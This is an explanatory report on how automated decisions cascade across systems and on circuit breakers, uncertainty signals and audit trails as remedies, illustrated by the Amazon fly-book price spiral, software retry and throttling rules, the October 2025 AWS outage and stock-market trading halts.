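# Circuit breakers, uncertainty and impact signals, and audit trails against cascading automated decisions

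## What is a cascade of automated decisions, and what is proposed against it?

An automated decision is a choice that software makes and carries out without a person approving that particular case. Such software prices books, declines card payments, places stock orders and moves web traffic from one data centre to another. Much of its input is the output of other software, so one program's mistake can become the basis for another's decision. A cascade is a chain in which one system's error or overload causes errors or overloads in others. People have long worried about cascades in connected systems. A newer worry is speed, because a cascade may finish before anybody notices that it has begun.

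This report covers three of the remedies that engineers, regulators and computer scientists have come up with. A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that halts or slows activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold, and later lets it resume. A meta-signal is information that a system sends along with an output to describe that output, such as how uncertain it is or how large its effects could be. An audit trail is a time-ordered record from which an outsider can reconstruct what a system decided, on what input and with what effect. All three address what happens after the first error and do not make that error less likely.

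Definitions of "cascade" vary. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses the word for any process in which the components of an AI product affect one another's results, even where one component dampens another. In the paper's invented example, a worker types "I'm feeling overwhelmed" into a company's mental-health chatbot. The chatbot retrieves the worker's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, a language model writes a crisis response, and a moment of stress ends up as a formal report. This is also a cascade in the narrower sense if the classification was wrong. The narrower sense is more useful for judging remedies because it specifies what a remedy has to stop.

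### How one failure becomes many

In a feedback loop, a system's output becomes part of its later input, either directly or through its effects on the world. Loop gain, g, is the factor by which one trip around the loop multiplies a disturbance, so a disturbance of size d has size d × gⁿ after n trips. Over ten trips, a disturbance of 100 shrinks to about 35 if the gain is 0.9 and grows to about 259 if it is 1.1. Because gain depends on the whole loop, a designer who inspects the parts one at a time cannot tell whether a disturbance will shrink or grow.

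A cascade can also spread without returning to where it started. Suppose each failure causes, on average, R further failures. The expected number of failures at the k-th step is then Rᵏ. If R is below 1, the chain eventually ends, and the expected total, counting the first failure, is 1/(1 − R), which is two failures when R is 0.5, ten when it is 0.9, and a hundred when it is 0.99. If R is above 1, the chain may still end early by chance, but if it continues past the first few steps, it usually grows until nothing is left that can fail. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, with little human direction at each step. Failures can easily branch in a group of agents, since several may read one agent's mistaken result. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025), a book chapter on the reliability of such agents, describes both this sideways spread and a vertical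 one. It divides an AI system into eleven layers, with hardware at the bottom and the agents on top, and predicts that failures will travel upward more often than downward, because the upper layers depend on the lower.

Load can cause a cascade even when no system passes an error to another. For example, ten servers that can each handle 100 units of work might share a load of 800, or 80 each. If one server fails, the remaining nine carry about 89 each. If a second fails, the remaining eight carry exactly 100 each. When a third fails, the load rises to about 114 each, and the last seven fail together. The first two failures had already used up all the spare capacity, but an observer who counted only broken machines would have thought the situation was under control.

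Real cascades mix these mechanisms. *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which several electricity companies control their customers' appliances and car chargers, and each company's software looks for the hour of lowest demand. They all find the same hour, so at two in the morning a vast number of devices switch on at once and strain the grid. If parts of the grid fail, the blackout may take down the communication networks that the companies need to switch the devices off again.

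### The book about flies

In the spring of 2011, a postdoctoral researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's out-of-print classic of developmental biology. Amazon listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. Eisen thought this was a joke, but when he reloaded the page the next day, the prices of both new copies had gone up (Eisen, 2011, *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*).

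The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) explained that Amazon lets outside retailers set their prices with algorithms that take competitors' prices into account. Eisen worked out the two sellers' rules by watching the page. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each round therefore multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684, a rise of nearly 27% a day and enough to double the price about every three days. The price peaked on April 18 at $23,698,655.93 plus $3.99 for shipping.

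Chiodo and Müller give profnath's factor as 0.9963, which would make the gain 1.2659, but this is a slip. The news agency UPI (2011) gives 0.9983, as does Anderson (2011) in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (written as 99.83%). With 0.9983, two full rounds from profnath's first recorded price of $1,730,045.91 and one more markup by bordeebook give a price within two dollars of the $3,536,675.57 that Eisen saw at the end of the second day. With 0.9963, the result is off by about $14,000. Eight further rounds at the correct gain bring the price to within $50 of the peak, which is a good fit for a model with two constants.

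Neither rule was foolish. Eisen supposes that profnath had a copy to sell and wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rivals, for example by asking $9.98 when a rival asked $10.00. Bordeebook's higher price is harder to explain. Eisen's preferred explanation is that bordeebook had no copy and counted on its many thousands of customer ratings to attract a buyer. It would then have bought profnath's copy and resold it, so it needed a margin over profnath's price. Eisen measured the factors, but these motives are conjecture.

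If the other seller had set a price of $100 by hand, either rule would have adjusted once and stopped, profnath's at $99.83 and bordeebook's at $127.06. Each rule used the rival's price as if it were independent of the seller's own, but after the first round it largely reflected the seller's own price. Neither algorithm had what Eisen calls "a built-in sanity check", and he observes that such a spiral needs only two sellers whose factors multiply to more than 1. With profnath's factor at 0.9983, any markup above about 0.17% would have started one. Bordeebook's 27% markup made prices climb fast enough to be noticed, whereas a 1% markup would have produced the same kind of loop but might have run for months before anyone noticed.

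Accounts differ on how the loop ended. On April 19 profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's rule set its price at $134.97. Eisen writes only that somebody noticed. UPI reports his guess that an Amazon worker corrected the prices by hand, while Anderson credits profnath. Chiodo and Müller add that the seller switched off its algorithm, which Eisen's account does not mention. According to Anderson, the price had risen again to $237.19 by April 23. The loop may have restarted, although applying the two old factors to the reset prices does not yield that figure.

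### The same loop at ten rounds a second

Because the loop turned once a day, Eisen could follow it for a week with amusement. Chiodo and Müller ask what would have happened at ten rounds a second, an easy pace for present-day computers. From a starting price of $20, they calculate, the book would have reached $2 million in under five seconds and $30 trillion, roughly the annual output of the United States, in under twelve. They used the misquoted factor, but the correct one only hastens things a little:

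| Rounds completed | Time at one round a day | Time at ten rounds a second | Price, starting from $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 days | 1 second | about $216 |
| 50 | 50 days | 5 seconds | about $2.9 million |
| 120 | about 4 months | 12 seconds | about $49 trillion |

Any given rise takes the same number of rounds at both speeds, but at the faster speed a person has less time to step in. No one would have paid $49 trillion for the book, and an ordinary limit in the software would eventually have stopped the increase. But many automated decisions take effect at once, without waiting for a buyer to agree, and the table is a fair warning about those.

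Chiodo and Müller call such events algorithmic collisions, in which algorithms that are acceptable in isolation interact in a shared environment and produce a result that nobody intended. They distinguish collision from collusion, in which algorithms work together to get around a rule. One of their examples is a dinner party. In the host's culture a guest's plate must never be empty, and in the guest's culture it is rude to leave food, so the host kept refilling the plate and the guest kept eating until a third person explained each custom to the other. They also count the 2010 flash crash in American stock markets and the trading firm Knight Capital's runaway orders in 2012 as collisions. They expect more collisions as companies deploy AI agents that interact where people can't see them.

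Chiodo and Müller give three reasons why putting a person in charge of watching may not be enough. One is speed. Another is that some loops are slow but hard to see. When developers train a generative AI model on text that earlier models produced, the new model's output becomes a little less varied and a little less coherent. No single step looks like an accident, but over several generations the loss adds up to what researchers call model collapse. The third reason is that people are themselves part of some loops. A recommendation algorithm on a social media platform offers somewhat more distressing material, the user watches it, and the algorithm responds by offering more. A viewer who has grown used to the material is a poor judge of how much more distressing it has become.

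The paper has less evidence on how common such collisions are. It is an early concept paper that relies on examples and a count of possible pairs. Among N systems there are N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 20 systems make 190 pairs, and fifty times as many systems make about 2,500 times as many pairs. Chiodo and Müller conclude that the risk will grow substantially if nobody acts, though they grant that interactions are not all equally risky. That concession matters because most pairs of systems never exchange anything, and most of those that do have no loop between them, or a loop with a gain below 1. The danger depends on how many loops have a gain above 1 and how fast those loops run, which a count of pairs doesn't measure. Eisen thought it impossible that he had found the only upward spiral on Amazon, which was a guess, though probably a correct one.

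### Three remedies tried on the book

The book is a convenient example of how the three remedies could apply, though no account of the case mentions either seller using any of them.

A circuit breaker could, for example, stop profnath's software from repricing once its price reaches ten times the starting level. At a gain of 1.2684 per round, the price is 8.5 times its starting level after nine rounds and 10.8 times after ten, so the breaker trips after round 10. A book that began at $20 stays at about $216. One breaker is enough to stop both sellers, because once profnath's price is fixed, bordeebook's rule adds its 27% once more and then leaves its own price unchanged. The breaker needs no cooperation from the rival and no diagnosis of what went wrong. At ten rounds a second, it would act within one second, faster than any human could. Neither a label on the price nor a log of past prices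 would stop the repricing by itself.

The breaker's weakness is that it responds only to a number. The designer has to choose the baseline carefully, because a breaker that compared each price with the previous day's would register a 27% rise every day and never reach a tenfold threshold. The price of an out-of-print book may also rise tenfold for legitimate reasons, such as its author winning a major prize. The halt would then be a false trip, one that occurs when no cascade is under way. When the breaker resets, allowing activity again, the climb restarts unless somebody has changed one of the two rules, and another tenfold rise takes another ten rounds. A kill switch, which stops a system outright and does not restart it by itself, prevents this repetition but leaves the seller with no automatic pricing until a person intervenes.

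Suppose instead that profnath's listing carries a meta-signal, a machine-readable label with the words "this price is copied from a competitor". Other sellers can then tell that the price contains no independent evidence of what the book is worth. Bordeebook's software could respond by giving the copied price less weight and mixing in an anchor of its own, such as the $35.54 price of the cheapest used copy. If w is the weight on the copied price, the loop gain becomes w × 1.2684, which is below 1 when w is less than about 0.79. With equal weights the gain is 0.63, and bordeebook's price settles at about $62. The sellers keep repricing every day without a halt, and no spiral forms.

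So a meta-signal can act from the first round, before any price is abnormal enough for a breaker to detect, and without interrupting business. But it works only if profnath labels its prices truthfully and bordeebook's software reads the label and changes its behaviour. If bordeebook ignores the label, the price still rises to $23.7 million, however accurate the label is. A label describing a price's likely effects would be even harder to supply. To write "another seller will raise its price by 27% of this figure within hours", profnath would have to know how bordeebook's algorithm works, and it evidently did not.

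An audit trail would have shown how the prices rose, though it would not have stopped them. If Amazon had kept a log linking each price to the price from which the seller's software had computed it, anyone could have followed the links back from $23,698,655.93 and found the same two sellers alternating, with the same two factors, back to the day the loop formed. Eisen needed days of reloading to find the pattern, and he could trace it only from the time he first looked. The log would also have shown who brought the price down on April 19 and whether the climb to $237.19 came from the same two rules, which the published accounts leave open. A seller needs this information to repair the rule rather than just restart it. A breaker's record would show that a price had passed a threshold, and a label would show that one price came from another, but neither would show the loop.

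Whether a log reveals the loop depends largely on who keeps it. Profnath's private records would show a long series of prices, each computed from a rival's, but not that the rival's prices were computed from profnath's. The rival's records would have the same gap, so each seller's log would look like an ordinary chain of decisions.

### Where the remedies come from

The circuit breaker is borrowed from electrical engineering. Chiodo and Müller point to the safety switches in homes, which cut the power immediately when they detect a fault, without asking the householder. Market regulators adopted the name for rules that suspend trading after prices fall steeply, and programmers of distributed software (software whose parts run on many machines and communicate over a network) use it for code that stops sending requests to a service that keeps failing. In machine learning, "circuit breakers"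 also refers to something different, a training method that interrupts harmful internal states of a language model.

Meta-signals come from no single field; any laboratory that reports a measurement with a margin of error is sending one. Audit trails are familiar from bookkeeping, and the idea of linking each item to its sources comes mostly from work on data provenance, the study of where data came from and what happened to it on the way. Decision provenance extends this to decisions by recording the chain of inputs to a decision and the decision's effects, across system boundaries. Recording across those boundaries is the hard part, as profnath's half of the loop suggests. Neumann and Singh observe that in AI supply chains each company can typically see only the components it manages, and that usually nobody can see all of them. They argue that publishing a model's inner workings does not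 solve this, because the software around the model may remain closed.

AI safety researchers took up parts of this toolkit early. The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), a map of the field that Richard Mallah wrote for a conference, lists several of them as separate research topics. One is detailed audit trails, which it compares to an aircraft's black box. These trails will need better techniques for filtering and summarising everything that an agent encounters, infers or decides. Another is the proposal that an agent should log and report more when risk or uncertainty is high, so that an uncertainty estimate would govern how much the audit trail records. A third is agents that safely accept an operator's command to stop, which is closer to a kill switch than to a circuit breaker. The document also includes "tripwires", but these are planted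 vulnerabilities that raise an alert when an agent exploits them.

Much the same holds for Xing and Lin eight years later. To defend against cascading failures, they propose checkpoints between the layers of an AI system, where a planning agent would refuse a model's output if the model's uncertainty exceeded a threshold, and would then use another method or call in a person. To address unforeseen behaviour in groups of agents, they propose causal tracing across agents and monitors that watch a group as a whole and can automatically halt the agents or roll back their actions. They present all of these as problems for future research.

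## How does a software circuit breaker work, and when does it make an outage worse?

The breaker in the book example froze a price, but the kind programmers use most often sits between a client, which is a program that sends requests over a network, and a server, the program that receives them. Every request passes through the breaker, a small piece of code on the client's side that counts failed requests. Programmers usually credit the idea to Michael Nygard's book *Release It!* (2007), although Marc Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, is not certain that it began there. Brooker is a critic of the pattern and an engineer at Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

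A breaker has three states, named as in electrical circuits, where a closed circuit carries current. While the breaker is closed, requests go through. When failures reach a threshold, the breaker opens, and every further request gets an immediate error without reaching the server. After a waiting time, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a test call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens again for another waiting time. The programmer has to choose the error threshold, the time window for counting errors, the waiting time and the number of test calls.

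Suppose a web shop sends 50 requests a second to a recommendation service, and each request times out after two seconds. The shop's circuit breaker trips, stopping these requests, when at least half of the results from the last ten seconds are failures. It then waits 15 seconds and sends one test call. At noon the service stops answering. Two seconds later, failures start arriving at 50 a second while old successes drop out of the ten-second window. At six seconds past noon the window holds 200 failures and 200 successes, so the breaker trips, and the shop shows its pages without suggestions. The first test call goes out at 21 seconds and times out at 23, so the breaker waits another 15 seconds. The service recovers at 30 seconds, but the breaker resets only at 38, when the second test call succeeds. The shop has sent 301 calls to the failed service instead of the 1,500 it would have sent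 without a breaker, but its customers have gone without suggestions for eight seconds longer than necessary.

With a five-second wait, the breaker would have reset two seconds after the service recovered, but two more test calls would have failed. With a one-minute window, it would not have tripped before the service was back. Besides choosing these settings, the programmer must decide what counts as an error. Martin Fowler's *Circuit Breaker*, a widely quoted description of the pattern, notes that some errors are a normal part of business and should not trip the breaker. A declined payment card would be an example.

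Refusing calls that would probably fail anyway mainly protects the client, because a slow failure can tie up more of its resources than a fast one. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering, gives an example. A group of servers has 1,000 threads, each handling one request at a time. It receives 1,000 requests a second, and each takes a tenth of a second, so about 100 threads are busy. Then 5% of the requests stop completing, and each of these holds its thread until a deadline of 100 seconds. Because 50 of these arrive every second, they alone would need 50 × 100 = 5,000 threads. Google calculates that the group can serve only 19.6% of its traffic, so about 80% of requests fail instead of 5%. Returning an immediate error for the 5% would have kept threads free for the rest.

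### Retries and how to ration them

When a request fails, a client commonly tries again. This often works if the fault was random, but it makes an overload worse by adding to the load that caused the failure. If a database is overloaded and each of the three layers of software above it makes up to four attempts, one click by a user can become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on the database. Retries from a single layer can also make an overload worse. In another of Google's examples, a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which come back a second later with the next 10,100, so it then rejects 200, then 300, and so on. Each rejected request returns once, which is a loop gain of 1, so the excess grows by 100 requests every second.

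*Handling Overload*, from the same book, describes Google's two retry budgets. A client may try any one request at most three times, and it may retry only while retries make up less than 10% of its traffic. When a server rejects nearly every request, the first budget alone lets the load almost triple, but the second holds it to about 1.1 times the original. If all three layers in the example above kept to the 10% budget, they would multiply the load by about 1.1³, or 1.33, instead of 64. Google also wants only the layer directly above the overloaded one to retry. That layer then passes up an error meaning that higher layers should not retry. Clients should also wait longer after each failure, and randomize the wait so that they don't all retry at once.

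Google's *Handling Overload* also describes client-side throttling, a gentler relative of the breaker that refuses only a share of the requests. Over the last two minutes, each client counts the requests that its application tried to make and the ones that the server accepted. It then refuses a new request, without sending it, with probability

max(0, (requests − K × accepts) / (requests + 1)).

With K = 2, 1,000 requests and 300 accepts, the probability that the client rejects a request is (1,000 − 600)/1,001, or about 40%. It is zero with 500 or more accepts and 99.9% with none, so about one request in a thousand still goes out as a test call. Without the 1 in the denominator, the client could stop sending requests entirely, according to a comment in Apache Beam's *Source code for apache_beam.io.components.adaptive_throttler*, an open-source version of the rule.

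If the server accepts a fixed number of requests per second, the client ends up sending K times that number. At K = 2 the server rejects one request for each one it accepts, and at K = 1.1 it rejects one for every ten it accepts. Google generally prefers 2, despite the wasted requests, because clients that send more detect sooner that the server has recovered.

All these rules depend on what a single client can observe, which may be very little. Brooker (2022), in *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, simulated 100 clients calling a service that failed at random. He compared a breaker that blocks only retries with a token bucket, in which each success adds a fraction of a token and each retry uses a whole one. Some clients happened to encounter more failures than others, so breakers started to trip at around half the intended failure rate. When Brooker divided the same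 traffic among more clients, the breakers tripped too early and the token buckets, which started full, emptied too late. Clients could share their counts, but they would then have to find and communicate with one another, which adds complexity.

### Overload that outlives its cause

An overload can continue after its original cause is gone. Bronson and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, named these events metastable failures and traced them to a feedback loop that keeps the system down. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) describes a simple case in which a system that can handle 300 requests a second receives 280. A brief disturbance slows it down, clients time out, and each repeats its request, which brings the load to 560. After the disturbance passes, the load still exceeds capacity, so requests keep timing out and clients keep repeating them. The machines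 stay busy, but mostly with requests that clients have already given up on.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, worked out how much load is safe. If a feedback loop can multiply the load by at most w_L and divide the capacity by at most w_C, the system always recovers by itself as long as its normal load stays below

C_stable = C_norm / (w_L × w_C),

where C_norm is its normal capacity. In the example, one retry per request makes w_L equal to 2, and if capacity does not shrink, the safe limit is 150 requests a second. At 280 the system runs well until something disturbs it for long enough. With two retries the limit falls to 100, and with unlimited retries there is no safe load at all. Companies operate above the limit on purpose because it is cheaper. Huang and colleagues mention a database that can answer 300 requests a second and sits behind a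 cache, a store of recent answers that takes care of 90% of the traffic. Together they can serve 3,000 requests a second, until the cache fails and the database gets all of them.

The same researchers describe 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, drawn from hundreds of public incident reports and one case inside Twitter. At least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable. Retries kept more than half of the failures going, and engineers shed load in over 55% of cases. Companies write public reports mainly about severe outages, so these shares are a poor guide to ordinary faults. The researchers also had to use their judgement where reports were vague. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes such failures as rare overall but surprisingly common in widely reported cloud outages.

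A breaker can end such a loop by cutting off the retries, but it can also restart it. In one of Google's examples, a service runs well at 10,000 requests a second, but its servers begin to crash at 11,000. Lowering the load to 9,000 then doesn't help, because only a fraction of the servers are up at any moment and each new one is overloaded as it starts. If 10% are healthy, the load has to fall to about 1,000 before the service can recover. A single test call can succeed even then, because a service with a tenth of its capacity can still answer one request. The breaker then resets, the full 10,000 requests a second return, and the servers crash again. Breakers that tripped at the same time on different clients may also reset at the same time.

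The remedy is to let traffic back in gradually, as Google advises, which also gives caches time to fill. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) applies breakers to the tools that AI agents call, and restores a tool's normal share of traffic only over several successful calls. Gradual recovery delays the return to full service after a short fault, but the delay is reasonable where overload is the likely cause.

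Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, think engineers rely too much on shedding load. They simulated a server that can handle 35 requests per time step, a normal load of 30, and a client that resends each unanswered request every four steps. After a small surge, the system recovered. After a larger one, the backlog grew without limit even though the load had returned to 30, because the server spent its effort on repeats of requests it had already answered. Making the client wait longer after each retry eliminated the failure. The researchers prefer to have the server handle original requests before retries, which prevents the failure without making clients wait but requires the server to tell the two apart. This addresses the retry loop itself, whereas a breaker interrupts the loop and may have to do so again.

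### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a cascade in which software made nearly all the early decisions. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Two programs keep its network addresses up to date in DNS, the internet's address book. The DNS Planner regularly produces a new plan of addresses, and three independent copies of the DNS Enactor put the plans into effect. Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one in force.

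On the night of October 19, in the company's Northern Virginia region, one Enactor ran unusually slowly. The Planner produced many newer plans in the meantime, and a second Enactor applied one of them and started to delete very old ones. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new plan with its old one, because the check it had made at the start was out of date. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted that plan because of its age, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region. The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair, so people had to repair them.

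Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 AM, after a little over two and a half hours, but the outage had also disrupted the system that manages AWS's physical servers. That system renews a lease on each server every few minutes, and a server without a lease cannot take on new work. The renewals depended on DynamoDB, so leases slowly expired during the outage. When the database came back, the system tried to renew so many leases at once that attempts timed out before it could finish them, and each timeout added more work to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it fits the definition of a metastable failure because the overload continued after its cause was gone. The engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 AM they throttled incoming work and began restarting selected machines, which emptied the queues, and by 5:28 AM every server had a lease again.

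The third stage involved automatic health checks that work much like a circuit breaker. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic over many servers, use these checks to take a failing server out of service and return it when it passes. A backlog had delayed the network settings of newly launched servers, and the health-check system put these servers into service before the settings arrived. Working equipment repeatedly failed and then passed its checks, so capacity kept leaving and rejoining the service. This switching overloaded the health-check system and delayed its checks, which triggered an automatic failover that removed capacity from whole zones of the region. At 9:36 AM engineers turned off the failover, which brought back all the healthy capacity and stopped the connection errors.

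These were false trips, and they removed capacity when the service had the least to spare. AWS announced a "velocity control" that limits how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. In the earlier example of ten servers sharing a load of 800, a limit of two removals would leave eight servers running exactly at capacity, however many healthy servers failed their checks. When the servers really are broken, the limit keeps some of them in use. AWS also switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it had fixed them, which is a kill switch in the sense used here.

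AWS says the event ended at 2:20 PM, so nearly twelve of its fourteen and a half hours came after the original fault was repaired. A smaller failure that night also showed that a breaker that counts failed calls cannot detect a wrong answer that arrives on time. AWS had built its customer support site to bypass an account-data system if that system stopped responding successfully. Instead, the system returned invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate users.

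### When only part of a service fails

Brooker's main objection to breakers is that large services rarely fail as a whole. He imagines a database that divides its records by name among three machines, or shards, for A–H, I–R and S–Z. When registration opens for a conference for people called Aaron, the first shard collapses under the load while the other two work normally. If a client sends a third of its requests to each shard, 33% of its requests fail. A breaker with a threshold of 50% never trips. One with a threshold of 25% trips and also blocks requests for Jane's and Tracy's records, which are on the working shards. Brooker concludes that breakers "turn partial failures into complete failures", which defeats the purpose of dividing the service.

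Each shard could have its own breaker. *Circuit Breakers Are Not Enough*, a short note on Brooker's argument, recommends tracking the health of each shard, but it also explains that the client must then know how the service divides its data, so neither side can easily change without the other. Each breaker would also measure only a third of the traffic, which would worsen the small-sample problem in Brooker's simulation. The server could instead report which part of it is overloaded, but this meta-signal would work only if clients acted on it.

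Throttling can also block requests to healthy shards. When the A–H shard fails, the server accepts two thirds of what the client sends. With K = 2, the client blocks nothing, because 2 × 2/3 is more than 1. With K = 1.1, the product is 0.73, so the client cuts its traffic to all three shards. The server then accepts fewer requests, and the client keeps cutting until it sends almost nothing. Google's formula suits a server that accepts a fixed number of requests, but when a server fails a fixed share of them, the formula behaves much like an on/off breaker that trips at a failure rate of 1 − 1/K.

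Load shedding leaves the decision to the server, which can measure its own load directly. AWS's *Using load shedding to avoid overload* explains that a server close to overload rejects excess requests so that it can answer the rest quickly enough to be useful. In Brooker's example, the A–H machine would turn away some of the Aarons and serve the others, without affecting anyone else. If requests carry priority labels, the server can drop the least important ones first. But rejecting requests also uses resources, and Google warns that a server can become overloaded even when most of its work is rejecting requests. Shedding therefore works best when clients also limit the requests they send. A breaker that blocks only retries, the version that Brooker simulated, complements it well because every user still gets a first attempt.

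How much the objection matters depends largely on whether the client can send its requests elsewhere. *From Conventional Multi-Vendor Failover to Adaptive API Routing* (2026) tested several rules on synthetic traffic for a client that could switch between outside providers. When the main provider failed partially, 98.5% of requests succeeded with a breaker and 94.8% without any switching. In a complete outage, the figures were 92.7% and 66.3%. When this breaker tripped, requests went to another provider, whereas Jane's records exist on only one shard. When the main provider became slow, traffic stayed with it for the full 20 minutes with or without the breaker, presumably because slow answers did not count as errors.

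### Slack's build system

There is more advice about circuit breakers than measurement of them in real use. Slack's *Slowing Down to Speed Up* reports on breakers that the messaging company added in 2020 to Checkpoint, its internal system for testing and releasing code. Requests to Checkpoint had been growing by 10% a month, and overload in one service regularly spread to others, sometimes in incidents that occupied several teams for days. When test results came late, programmers requested the same tests again, which made the queue longer.

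Slack put the breakers in Checkpoint, where they read health measurements from the services that the tests depend on. In Slack's published code for one breaker, each reading is kept for 60 seconds and the breaker opens when the error rate reaches 5. While a breaker is open, Checkpoint postpones tests or drops those that no longer matter, such as tests of code that a programmer has since replaced. The breakers have no half-open state, because postponed jobs start again when the readings improve. If the measurements are unavailable, the breaker stays closed and requests go through. This prevents a monitoring fault from halting all work, but it removes the protection if monitoring fails in the same incident as the service. Slack's engineers had the breakers only send alerts for a while before allowing them to stop anything.

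Over the following two years, Slack counted no cascading failures in its internal tools, where they had been common before. Some engineers had feared that postponing tests would delay results, but waiting times stayed steady because many of the postponed tests would have failed on an overloaded system and needed another run. Slack reported these figures itself and had no comparison group. It also dropped outdated tests and changed other parts of its testing process in the same period, so the breakers may explain only part of the improvement. The setting also suited circuit breakers, because a test can wait an hour without much harm and Checkpoint had health data for every service it was protecting.

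## Have trading halts stopped cascades in markets?

Delaying a test for an hour does Slack's programmers little harm, but an investor who cannot sell for 15 minutes may lose a lot of money. Because everybody knows the rules in advance, a trading halt can also change what people do before it begins. Despite these risks, American markets have had circuit breakers since 1988, according to the broker Moomoo's *What is Circuit Breakers?*, almost twenty years before Nygard's book described them to programmers.

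They were introduced after the crash of October 1987. Part of the selling that month came from portfolio insurance, a strategy in which large investors tried to limit their losses by selling stock-index futures as prices fell. (A future is a contract to trade something at an agreed price on a later date, so the price of an index future moves with the shares in the index.) These sales lowered prices further, which prompted more sales. Each investor's rule treated the market price as given, much as the two booksellers' algorithms did.

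A halt breaks this loop for a while, because no order can trigger another while nothing trades. It also gives people time to find out what is happening and decide whether to buy. This second effect matters more in the long run, since a market that reopens with the same sellers and no new buyers will keep falling.

### Today's rules for American stocks

The market-wide circuit breaker compares the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with its previous close. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) gives the thresholds as falls of 7%, 13% and 20%. A fall of 7% or 13% stops trading for 15 minutes, but only if the index reaches that threshold between 9:30 AM and 3:25 PM. A fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day. According to the trading firm Optiver's *5 things you should know about* these halts, they cover every stock on the American exchanges, as well as stock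 options, and each level can trigger only once a day. If the index closed at 6,000 yesterday, the first halt comes at 5,580 and the second at 5,220, so the index has to fall another 360 points after the first halt before trading stops again.

Single stocks have their own circuit breaker, called limit up-limit down (LULD). The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), written by the exchanges and the industry regulator that run the system, explains how it works. Software averages the prices of a stock's trades over the past five minutes to get a reference price, and the stock may trade only within a band around that price. For large companies with a share price above $3 the band is usually 5% each way, and for most smaller ones above $3 it is 10%. A large company's stock with a reference price of $25 can therefore trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest offer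 to sell falls to $23.75, the stock enters a limit state, and traders have 15 seconds to accept the offer or withdraw it. If they do neither, trading in that stock stops for five minutes.

Because the baseline moves, this breaker can miss a slow slide, just as a day-by-day comparison would have missed the fly book's climb. A stock that falls steadily by 4% every five minutes is never more than about 3% below its recent average, so it stays inside a 5% band while losing 39% in an hour. The market-wide breaker has a fixed baseline for the day, but such a slide would trigger it only if most of the index also fell.

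In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states and 10,763 five-minute pauses, or about 43 pauses per trading day. About one limit state in nine turned into a pause, about the same share as in 2024, although limit states had risen by 29%. In most cases, then, 15 seconds was long enough for somebody to take or withdraw the offer. About 65% of the pauses were in smaller companies' stocks priced at $3 or more, which make up 41% of the securities covered.

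The committee concluded that the bands needed no adjustment, but its counts support a narrower conclusion, that the first stage filters out most brief disturbances before the second stage stops trading. They don't show how many of the 10,763 pauses interrupted a cascade. If trading in a company's shares paused because its new drug had just failed a trial, that would be a false trip, but the table counts it the same as a pause that stopped a runaway algorithm.

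### Five seconds on May 6, 2010

The flash crash is the case people cite most often in favour of halts. Share prices had already been falling for much of that day when an automated program began to sell a large number of E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500. The sale set off aggressive selling by others, and the index lost about 3% in four minutes, according to PLANSPONSOR's summary of the official findings, *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* (2010). Other traders' algorithms bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another. Chiodo and Müller add that a trader had helped to trigger the crash by spoofing, or placing large orders that he intended to cancel.

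FIA's *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting of Joint Advisory Committee* reports figures from the staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, showing that trading volume in the E-mini between 2:30 and 3:00 PM was ten times its average, while the number of contracts that buyers were bidding for fell notably. When algorithms pass the same contracts back and forth, each trade adds to volume, but none of the algorithms becomes a lasting buyer. A program that used volume to estimate how many more sales the market could absorb would have badly overestimated the number.

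At 2:45 PM a circuit breaker called stop logic paused E-mini trading for five seconds at CME, the exchange where the E-mini trades. CME designed this breaker to stop cascades of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Suppose that a fall of one point triggers stop-loss orders for 120 contracts, and that selling 100 contracts pushes the price down by one point. The loop gain is then 1.2, so each fall leads to another that is 1.2 times as large. During the pause, traders can enter new orders, which the exchange matches against the waiting stop-loss orders. Five seconds is very short for a person, but many algorithms can respond in that time. If enough buyers arrive that it takes sales of 200 contracts to move the price by a point, the gain drops to 0.6 and the cascade dies out.

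Prices then recovered. CME Group (2010) claimed that the pause had let traders supply much-needed orders, "ultimately leading to the market rally that restored equilibrium" in shares that day. CME was describing its own breaker, but in slides shown at a meeting with the CFTC that month, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010), which regulates American stock markets, also dated the start of the rebound to the pause, though it labelled its findings preliminary. FIA's figures are consistent with a partial recovery in trading conditions, as the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal but the number of waiting orders remained much lower than before.

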